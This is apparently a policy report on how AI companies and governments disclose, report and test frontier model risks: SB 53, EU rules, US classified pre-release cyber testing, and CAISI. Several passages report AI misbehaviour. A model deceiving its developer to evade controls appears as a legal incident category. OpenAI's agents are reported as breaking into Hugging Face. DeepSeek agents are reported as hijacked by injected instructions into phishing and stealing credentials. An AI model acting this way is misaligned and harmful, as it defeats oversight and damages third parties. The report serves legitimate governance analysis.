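Companies are particularly vague about when they would tell a government that a model is dangerous. In the framework it published in May 2025, Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the company's ordinary level of protection. Anthropic specified what would trigger the notice, but not which agency it would tell, how soon, or what information it would include. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that it aimed to share information with appropriate authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it didn't promise to do so. The company itself would also judge whether its safeguards had mitigated the risk.

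Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" throughout the frameworks, including in passages about whether to stop development. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a company can't predict every danger or know in advance which official to call. But it could still promise to notify at least one named agency within a fixed number of days.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risks, asked developers in a survey whether a written policy requires them to notify outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds their "unacceptable-risk" threshold, even if they never release the model. The possible answers included no policy, notice to a regulator only, and notice to a regulator followed by a public summary once that was safe. Covering unreleased models is important because a spy can steal one, and the company's own staff may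 already be using it.

### What three sets of rules require

According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In Europe, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and a Code of Practice explains in detail how developers can meet them. Companies may decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, but must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

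| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | European Union: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Public | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
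| Officials only | Summaries of risks from models used inside the company; incident reports | Incident reports | Full framework, full model reports and incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on the most serious risks | No special protection in the Act | Protection under general EU whistleblower law |
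| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework, follow it and explain any important change within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

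Companies also send California's emergency services office summaries, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This fills part of the gap that the Future of Life Institute asked about. The public doesn't see these summaries because the law exempts them from public records requests.

The European rules send much more of the material to officials. A developer gives the EU's AI Office its complete framework. It also gives the office a full report on a model's risks, normally before putting that model on the market. The public gets summaries at most. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary and keeps its older Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

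Anthropic also has two documents. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its existing policy. Stelling and colleagues scored only the older policy because it was more comprehensive.

Companies have a good reason to keep the two separate. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so each promise it adds to the legal document increases its risk of a fine. A developer could break a promise that "we will pause training if safeguards fail" but could hardly break one that "we may consider pausing." Stelling and colleagues added that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear. The law makes promises more reliable, but it may also lead companies to make fewer and weaker ones. A minimum standard for what the framework must promise would remove much of this incentive, but SB 53 mostly lists the subjects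 a framework must cover.

### Which incidents count, and when the clock starts

An incident deadline matters only if the incident is one that the law covers. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
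- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. So a theft of model weights that hasn't yet hurt anyone falls outside the first item, although a warning would help most before anyone is hurt.

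The European Code has shorter deadlines for the worst cases and covers more events. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights. It has ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

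These periods start at different times. California's 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident. The European deadlines begin when it learns that its model was involved, and New York's 72 hours begin when it determines that an incident has occurred. Investigating which of several AI systems carried out an attack can take weeks, so a company that investigates slowly could report late without missing a deadline. A report under New York's 72-hour rule may therefore not arrive sooner than one under California's 15-day rule.

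The first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts that California officials said the incident fell short of the state's threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called the gap in the law a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

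Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law covered this break-in but may not cover future ones. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, recommended that lawmakers require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also proposed trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, which would partly address the worry that companies required to report problems will look less hard for them.

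### Whistleblowers and penalties

An official who receives a misleading report will usually have no way to know that it is misleading. The company's employees might know, so whistleblower rules matter as much as reporting duties.

SB 53 forbids companies from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep those who use it informed. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many of the people most likely to come across a problem by accident. An engineer who works on making training faster and notices a falsified test result, for example, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell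 (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies.

Under the European Code, companies should tell staff every year about their whistleblower policy and should not retaliate against anyone who gives information to the authorities. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has also covered breaches of the AI Act.

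California's maximum penalty is much smaller than Europe's. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $1 million per violation in California, or 0.005% of its revenue, and up to $600 million in Europe. A California case could still hurt a company's reputation, and fines for multiple violations can add up, but the fine alone wouldn't make a large developer delay a profitable release.

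Regulators have had little time to use these powers. New York's law isn't yet in force, and the European Commission has been able to fine AI developers only since August 2026.

### Whether companies are becoming more open

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the longest record of how much AI companies disclose. It gives each company a point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, such as how it got its training data, how much computing power it used, what risks it tested for and how people use the model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in the December 2025 edition.

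IBM came first in that edition with 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic got 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

The average fell by 17 points partly because the set of companies changed. The four companies added in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only about 22, while the five that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell less, from about 55 to 49, and some of that decline may reflect the researchers' revisions to the questions in 2025 rather than a change in behaviour. Some of the nine changed much more than the average. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95.

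Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquired its training data, although OpenAI had written that the data included public information from the internet and information from partners, users, and human trainers. That is presumably true of almost every large developer, so readers learn very little about OpenAI from it.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but OpenAI might lose more by doing so, since IBM's models aren't at the frontier and rivals have less to gain from copying them. The index can't yet show whether compulsory disclosure works, because SB 53 took effect after the December 2025 edition.

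### Disclosing a fact and having someone verify it

IBM's score of 95 measures how much it disclosed, but the researchers didn't inspect IBM's computers to check whether all of it was true. The same limit applies to the G7 reports and the safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues pointed out that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company that writes little is any less careful than one that writes well.

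How much readers have to trust a company's report depends on the kind of claim it makes. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, and anyone with access to a model can repeat a public test and compare the score. But if a company reports that its staff spent three months trying to get weapons advice from an unreleased model and failed, readers have to trust that the staff were skilled, that they tried hard and that the company didn't leave out an embarrassing result. The claims that matter most for judging catastrophic risk are mostly of this kind.

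Such statements are somewhat more believable when the law requires them. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company's lawyers now have a reason to read the safety report closely. They may correct it or make it vaguer. The state still has to find out that a statement is false, and the law doesn't require companies to use outside evaluators. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

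Europe comes closer than California to verifying what companies report, but the public can read less of it. The Code calls for independent evaluators to test developers' riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand access to a model and evaluate it itself. If it does, it will learn whether the developer's report was accurate, but it has no general duty to publish what it finds.

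Bogen and colleagues recommended that companies mark which parts of their voluntary G7 reports have been independently audited, and state who audited them, when, and what the auditor found. Readers could then see which answers rest on the company's word alone.

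## The 2026 US order on classified testing before release

Officials who test a model themselves don't have to rely on its developer's report. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to match instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk reported that these were the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST didn't explain what had changed.

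By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. NIST announced the total but didn't list the evaluations, so readers couldn't tell which models CAISI had tested or what it had found.

Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the US set up in 2024. Its members join in evaluations and regularly give feedback. CAISI convenes the taskforce and deals with the companies, so specialists in viruses or power grids, for example, can judge the results in their own fields without negotiating separately for access to the model. The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where these experts can compare a model's answers with secret information, as NNSA did with Claude.

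Four weeks later, President Trump gave the main decisions about models' hacking abilities to a different agency, the NSA.

### What Section 3 sets up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to create a testing scheme, and put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the work. NIST only had to be available for consultation, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

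Clause (a) requires these agencies to develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own model's scores.

The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. The phrase follows a sentence about choosing the threshold, so it could mean deciding where to set the threshold, which model has crossed it, or both. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) took it to include the decision on each model. The director doesn't have to consult NIST on this decision, despite CAISI's experience.

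Clause (b) contains the voluntary part. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose which organisations get this early access, in order to promote secure innovation and strengthen the computer security of critical infrastructure.

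Under the order, the 30 days come before the partners get the model, though people often describe them as a review before public release. The public waits longer, and the order doesn't limit how much longer. Mondaq, a legal news service, reported that officials had earlier considered a 90-day review. The order allows "up to" 30 days, so testers may get less. Even the full 30 days usually contain only 20 to 22 working days, just enough to meet the 20 that the European code considers appropriate for most evaluations.

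Clause (c) prevents officials from treating Section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but it doesn't stop them from using powers they already have under other laws.

### One model's path through the process

Suppose an imaginary American company, Larch, has nearly finished a model called Larch 4. Larch's testers find that Larch 4 breaks into simulated networks far more often than any model on the market.

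Larch doesn't know the threshold, so it asks the government. Officials run the classified tests, and the NSA director decides that Larch 4 is covered. Larch could still refuse to go further, but it gives officials access. For the next 30 days they study what a skilled attacker could do with the model.

Larch and the officials then choose a hospital chain, a bank and a power company as trusted partners. These partners use Larch 4 to search their own computers for weaknesses and repair them before criminals can get the same help. (A clearinghouse set up under another part of the order coordinates repairs to flaws in widely used software.) Finally, Larch puts the model on sale.

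| Step | What Larch learns | What the government learns | What everyone else learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch tests the model | Its own results, but not the threshold | Nothing, unless Larch tells it | Nothing |
| The NSA director decides | That the model is covered, and any scores that officials share | The model's scores and how far they exceed the threshold | Nothing |
| Officials examine the model | Whatever officials pass on | What the model can do in expert hands | Nothing |
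| Larch and officials choose partners | Who the partners are | Who the partners are | Partners learn what the model can do on their own systems; the public learns what Larch announces |
| Larch releases the model | How customers use it | Whatever Larch or its customers report | The public can use the model and read what Larch publishes |

If Larch were large enough for California's SB 53 to apply, it would have to publish a report with Larch 4. The public might learn from the report that officials had tested the model, but not necessarily what they found.

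Section 3 gives officials no power to stop the release if they find something alarming during the 30 days, and it doesn't define a score that a model must achieve to count as safe. They could ask Larch to wait, or they could use another law. In June 2026, they asked OpenAI to limit a release and used export controls against Anthropic.

### What officials did before they had a framework

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Such controls usually restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, but Anthropic had to withdraw these models from the public altogether. Customers who depended on them lost access without warning. De Mooy reported that the shutdown lasted 19 days.

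Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts how OpenAI restricted access to its new model, GPT-5.6, for about two weeks. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but had changed this "at the request of the US government". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

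Government records show that officials were approving partners for early access to the most capable models before they had finished writing the rules for doing so. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an index of documents that the government compiled for a lawsuit. The index lists 28 messages to AI developers, dated 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The first message predates the written framework by five weeks.

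### The framework that the White House kept private

The White House announced on Monday 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On Tuesday officials went through the framework with an invited group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia, but companies that weren't invited didn't get to see it.

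People briefed on the meetings gave reporters some of the contents. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, here meaning that its developer doesn't publish the weights. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose risks to national security, but the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several agencies would review them. Companies should submit versions as close as possible to the ones they plan to release.

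Employees would also have limited access to a model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took these employees to be the developer's own staff. If that is right, the rule would reduce the danger from models that companies use internally before release, but a company that uses its newest model to write software would have to stop using it, or use it less, for up to a month.

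Leaving out open models creates a large gap. A developer can withdraw a closed model if someone discovers a danger after release, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall open weights that other people have copied. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models. Nolan noted that the most capable open models come from Chinese companies that worry Washington. Those companies might not have volunteered anyway, and CAISI can still test their models after release, as it did with Kimi K3. On 5 August, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials might extend the scheme to open models.

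Smaller developers also worried that they could lose business if their models didn't qualify for review and customers came to see the reviewed models as approved by the government, even if the smaller developers' models were less dangerous.

The White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked for its release (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. It wanted to see the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret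 rules for AI model release*, 2026).

The two sides agreed in September on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's description of the index does show that the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. For the legal authority, the government pointed to a May draft of the executive order, which it also withheld.

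The government's reasons for keeping the framework secret seem to have changed. In August a White House official suggested to Axios that it wasn't classified, but said that documents being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information, warning that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

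### How voluntary the scheme is

Section 3 doesn't require any company to take part and contains no penalty for refusing. De Mooy pointed out that a president can't create a licensing system by executive order without using powers that Congress has already granted. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could miss important models if major developers declined to join.

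Companies still have strong reasons to join, and *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, describes two of them. The benchmark is classified, so a company can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. Officials also help choose the first users, so taking part can give a company a commercial advantage.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, went further and argued that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, so the scheme was voluntary in name only. The timing fits this argument, since OpenAI agreed to limit its release two weeks after Anthropic lost access to its market, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI agreed because it feared the same treatment. OpenAI described its preview as part of continuing work with the government, and it might have accepted a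 short delay anyway. The think tank also conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

The objection comes from free-market advocates as well as Trump's opponents on the left. Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach as a step in the right direction, PBS News reported, but worried about how much discretion the NSA director had.

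Clause (c) offers little protection to a company that doesn't want to submit a model because, under another section, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A company under pressure to submit a model would have to sue under some other law, and its model might be off the market during the case.

Participation under Section 3 is voluntary, but a developer also has to consider what officials might do with their other powers. The best evidence that developers have a real choice would be a company that refused a review, released a covered model on schedule and suffered no consequences. Outsiders would have trouble recognising such a case because the list of participants is secret.

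### Who gets to use a model first

Giving defenders early access is sensible. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's computers is as useful to a criminal as to the hospital, but the hospital needs time to install a fix. In the order, Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations seldom have large security teams.

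Early access also has commercial and political value. A bank that gets a new model a month before its competitors may use it for more than repairing software. De Mooy reported in August that roughly 100 organisations had access, with no published criteria for choosing them. The Center for American Progress gave the hypothetical example of a government that secretly made the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excluded the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did because the criteria and the names are secret.

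The index suggests that developers propose customers and officials clear them. The government withheld the names partly because it had derived them from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Choosing customers this way would be quick, and developers would already know something about the organisations. But a small water company that has never bought from a frontier developer might not appear on any list, even though it needs the help more than a large bank does.

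*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that it was also unclear in August whether foreign governments could become trusted partners. The question was still open in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

### Which parts need to be secret

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret besides the risk that models could learn the answers. A developer that knew the exact threshold could avoid a review by adjusting its model to score just below it. The tests may also include methods of attack that American intelligence has observed or uses. A hostile government could study the tests to learn which of its own methods the NSA has detected and which American systems are easiest to attack.

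The names of partners are also sensitive, because thieves could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model to work out where to steal it. The Congressional Research Service raised a related concern that the government's own computers will become a more attractive target because they will hold details of models and threats in one place.

These arguments are much weaker for the scheme's rules. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that officials may need to classify the benchmark. But he told The Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." A hacker would gain little from learning when the 30 days begin, whether officials can extend them, or how a company can challenge a decision.

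The US government already publishes its rules but keeps its assessment methods secret for other technologies with both civilian and military uses. De Mooy gave the example of encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. For decades, officials published the key lengths at which export restrictions applied, so companies could work out their obligations, but kept their assessment methods classified.

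The danger of an AI model is harder to measure than the length of an encryption key. The nearest equivalent is the amount of computing used in training, which a company can estimate in advance. But De Mooy warned that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because developers can improve a model cheaply after its main training. She suggested using a public measure only to identify models that need a closer look, and testing them in secret. A company would then know early whether to expect a review, but not which attacks the NSA would try.

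Defenders of the secrecy also argued that the framework was still changing. Agencies often publish documents they expect to change, and NIST did so in November with its draft guide to measuring uplift. De Mooy proposed that the government at least publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Those figures could stay accurate even if the framework changed.

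### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. Other agencies are consulted in developing the benchmark, but they are also insiders, and the order doesn't assign any outside expert to catch their mistakes.

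Such mistakes are likely if the agency runs too few tests. Suppose a model is covered if it completes a simulated attack at least half the time, and Larch 4's true success rate is 40%. In ten attempts, it would have about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times, and officials would then wrongly classify it as covered. With 100 attempts, the chance of that mistake would fall to about 3%. An outside assessor could insist on the larger number without revealing anything about the attack.

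The NSA also has its own interest in models that are good at hacking, because it breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones. The Congressional Research Service expected agencies to examine models for both offensive and defensive uses. The order calls for rules on how the government may use a model during the 30 days, but those rules belong in the unpublished framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA may use a developer's model to search for flaws in foreign systems, or whether it must report the flaws it finds.

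The federation proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government under contracts that restrict their outside work. They already have secure buildings and staff with experience in AI and computer security, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when independent assessors check cloud computing services for federal use.

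This would be an improvement, though it would add time and cost. An assessor could notice a badly designed test or a borderline result that the NSA had treated as certain. However, the proposed centres work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so although they would be independent of AI companies, they would be less independent of the agency they were checking. The public would also have to trust a second organisation whose findings it couldn't read, unless the assessor published a short unclassified verdict.

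The federation wanted NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A rule might, for example, favour companies that run power grids or maintain widely used software. Applicants could then see whether they qualified, and a rejected company would have grounds for complaint if a similar competitor was accepted. NIST may be less independent than it seems, because staff at its testing centre have begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

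Others would move the whole system out of the security agencies. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, is a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge. She told Nolan that oversight belongs where people can see and question it. A civilian agency would still need the NSA's help to judge the most advanced attacks, but it could publish the rules and answer for its decisions.

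### A benchmark for hacking only

The order's benchmark measures only hacking ability. If Larch's next model were mediocre at hacking but could help a novice make a dangerous virus, it would fall below the threshold. CAISI might still test it for biological risks under a voluntary agreement, but Section 3 would give Larch no reason to submit it. The leaked framework refers more broadly to national security risks but doesn't define them, so a developer can't tell whether biological risks count.

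The order focuses narrowly on hacking for practical reasons. Trump issued it after Anthropic announced in April that Mythos was a large advance in hacking, and the NSA knows far more about computer attacks than about biological viruses. Hacking is also easier to test. A computer can check within seconds whether a model has broken into a simulated network, whereas a biological uplift trial may need dozens of participants and months of laboratory work.

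Even for hacking, a test of ability covers only part of the danger. Two models may be equally good at breaking into computers, but one may be much more likely to do it without permission. Officials would need to watch how each model behaves over many ordinary tasks to tell them apart. A review that begins when a model is almost ready for launch would also come too late to prevent accidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal work that involved an unreleased model.

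## The US testing centre stops publishing, and Britain's access is disputed

CAISI kept testing frontier models after Trump signed the June 2026 order, but administration officials told it to stop publishing reports on them. Three months later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from Britain's AISI until American officials had tested them. The decisions did not end the testing partnerships, but they reduced what people outside the US government could learn from them.

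### What CAISI used to publish

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others that it had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark.

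In CAISI's security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also ran the models as agents in a simulated environment and tried to divert them with malicious instructions. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

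The jailbreak result is more useful than the hijacking result because it includes both rates. For hijacking, NIST's announcement gives only a ratio of 12 to 1, which could mean rates of 12% and 1% or of 96% and 8%. A business deciding whether to let a DeepSeek agent read its email would want the actual rates.

Trump's AI Action Plan had required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." But on 1 May 2026, CAISI published a result that suited him less. It found that a new model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026).

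The same evaluation put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. To get that figure, CAISI borrowed a method from school exams called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model completes the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 had an even chance. DeepSeek V4 was about as able as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

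DeepSeek's own figures had put its model level with American models only two months old. Part of the difference came from the choice of tests, as these two software engineering benchmarks suggest:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (built by CAISI and not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek V4 was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public test and 16 points behind on the private one. That doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained its model on the public questions, because the tests measure different skills. (In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language.) But CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on them. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running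 the model properly.

The public learned about American models from these reports too, since CAISI named the ones it used for comparison and gave their scores.

### The halt in June

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources.

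The reported reason was that CAISI should wait while agencies carried out the executive order. Officials were also increasingly worried that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. On the record, a White House spokeswoman said only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

A pause made some sense in June, because the NSA was about to set a classified threshold for hacking ability and a public score for a new model might have helped outsiders work out where it was. But the White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework, and the Associated Press was still reporting in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. By then, waiting for the order to take effect was no longer a good enough reason for the pause.

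Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, one of the companies that CAISI tests, had called for a stronger CAISI the week before the story appeared, and the Associated Press later reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That doesn't show that OpenAI wanted CAISI's results published.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also supported having the NSA work alongside CAISI. His request would still let CAISI keep the most dangerous details secret.

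### What CAISI still published

The halt was less complete than the news reports suggest. According to NIST, CAISI published assessments of three Chinese models after June: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In October CAISI helped write the guidance on agents that get out of control, and in November it published the draft guide to measuring uplift.

Some of this was detailed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, is 21 pages long. It found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, then six months old, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, then four months old. These findings would be useful to anyone worried about hackers using free Chinese models.

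However, none of the three assessments covered an American model. NIST's list includes no full report on an unreleased American model since CAISI and AISI tested o1 in December 2024, so the public was already learning little about such models before the halt. The halt made CAISI less likely to resume publishing those reports, at a time when the models were becoming much better at hacking.

The comparisons also became vaguer in at least one case. In May, CAISI gave scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 by name. In the text of their July report on Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI referred to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. They reported that these models took full control of the target software in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 never did. A bank that uses American models couldn't tell from this which ones had succeeded. CAISI and AISI didn't explain the change, and it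 may have been unrelated to the halt.

CAISI reportedly also stopped publishing findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked about this in August. Khanna (2026) pointed out that Trump's plan had told CAISI to publish such findings where appropriate. In 2025 CAISI had reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

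Khanna asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September why officials had blocked CAISI's model assessments and removed documents about its testing agreements. He also asked why two directors had left within months. In November, the White House still wasn't answering the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

### A small budget and no permanent director

The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director of CAISI in April 2026, four days after he started. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been running CAISI since then.

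ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios differ because Transformer also counted half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, which brings CAISI to about $15 million for the year.

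Members of Congress have proposed increasing CAISI's funding. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise it to $20 million and write the centre's duties into law, which would make the centre harder for an administration to sideline. Sponsors wanted a larger sum, but House rules stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by another committee. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million.

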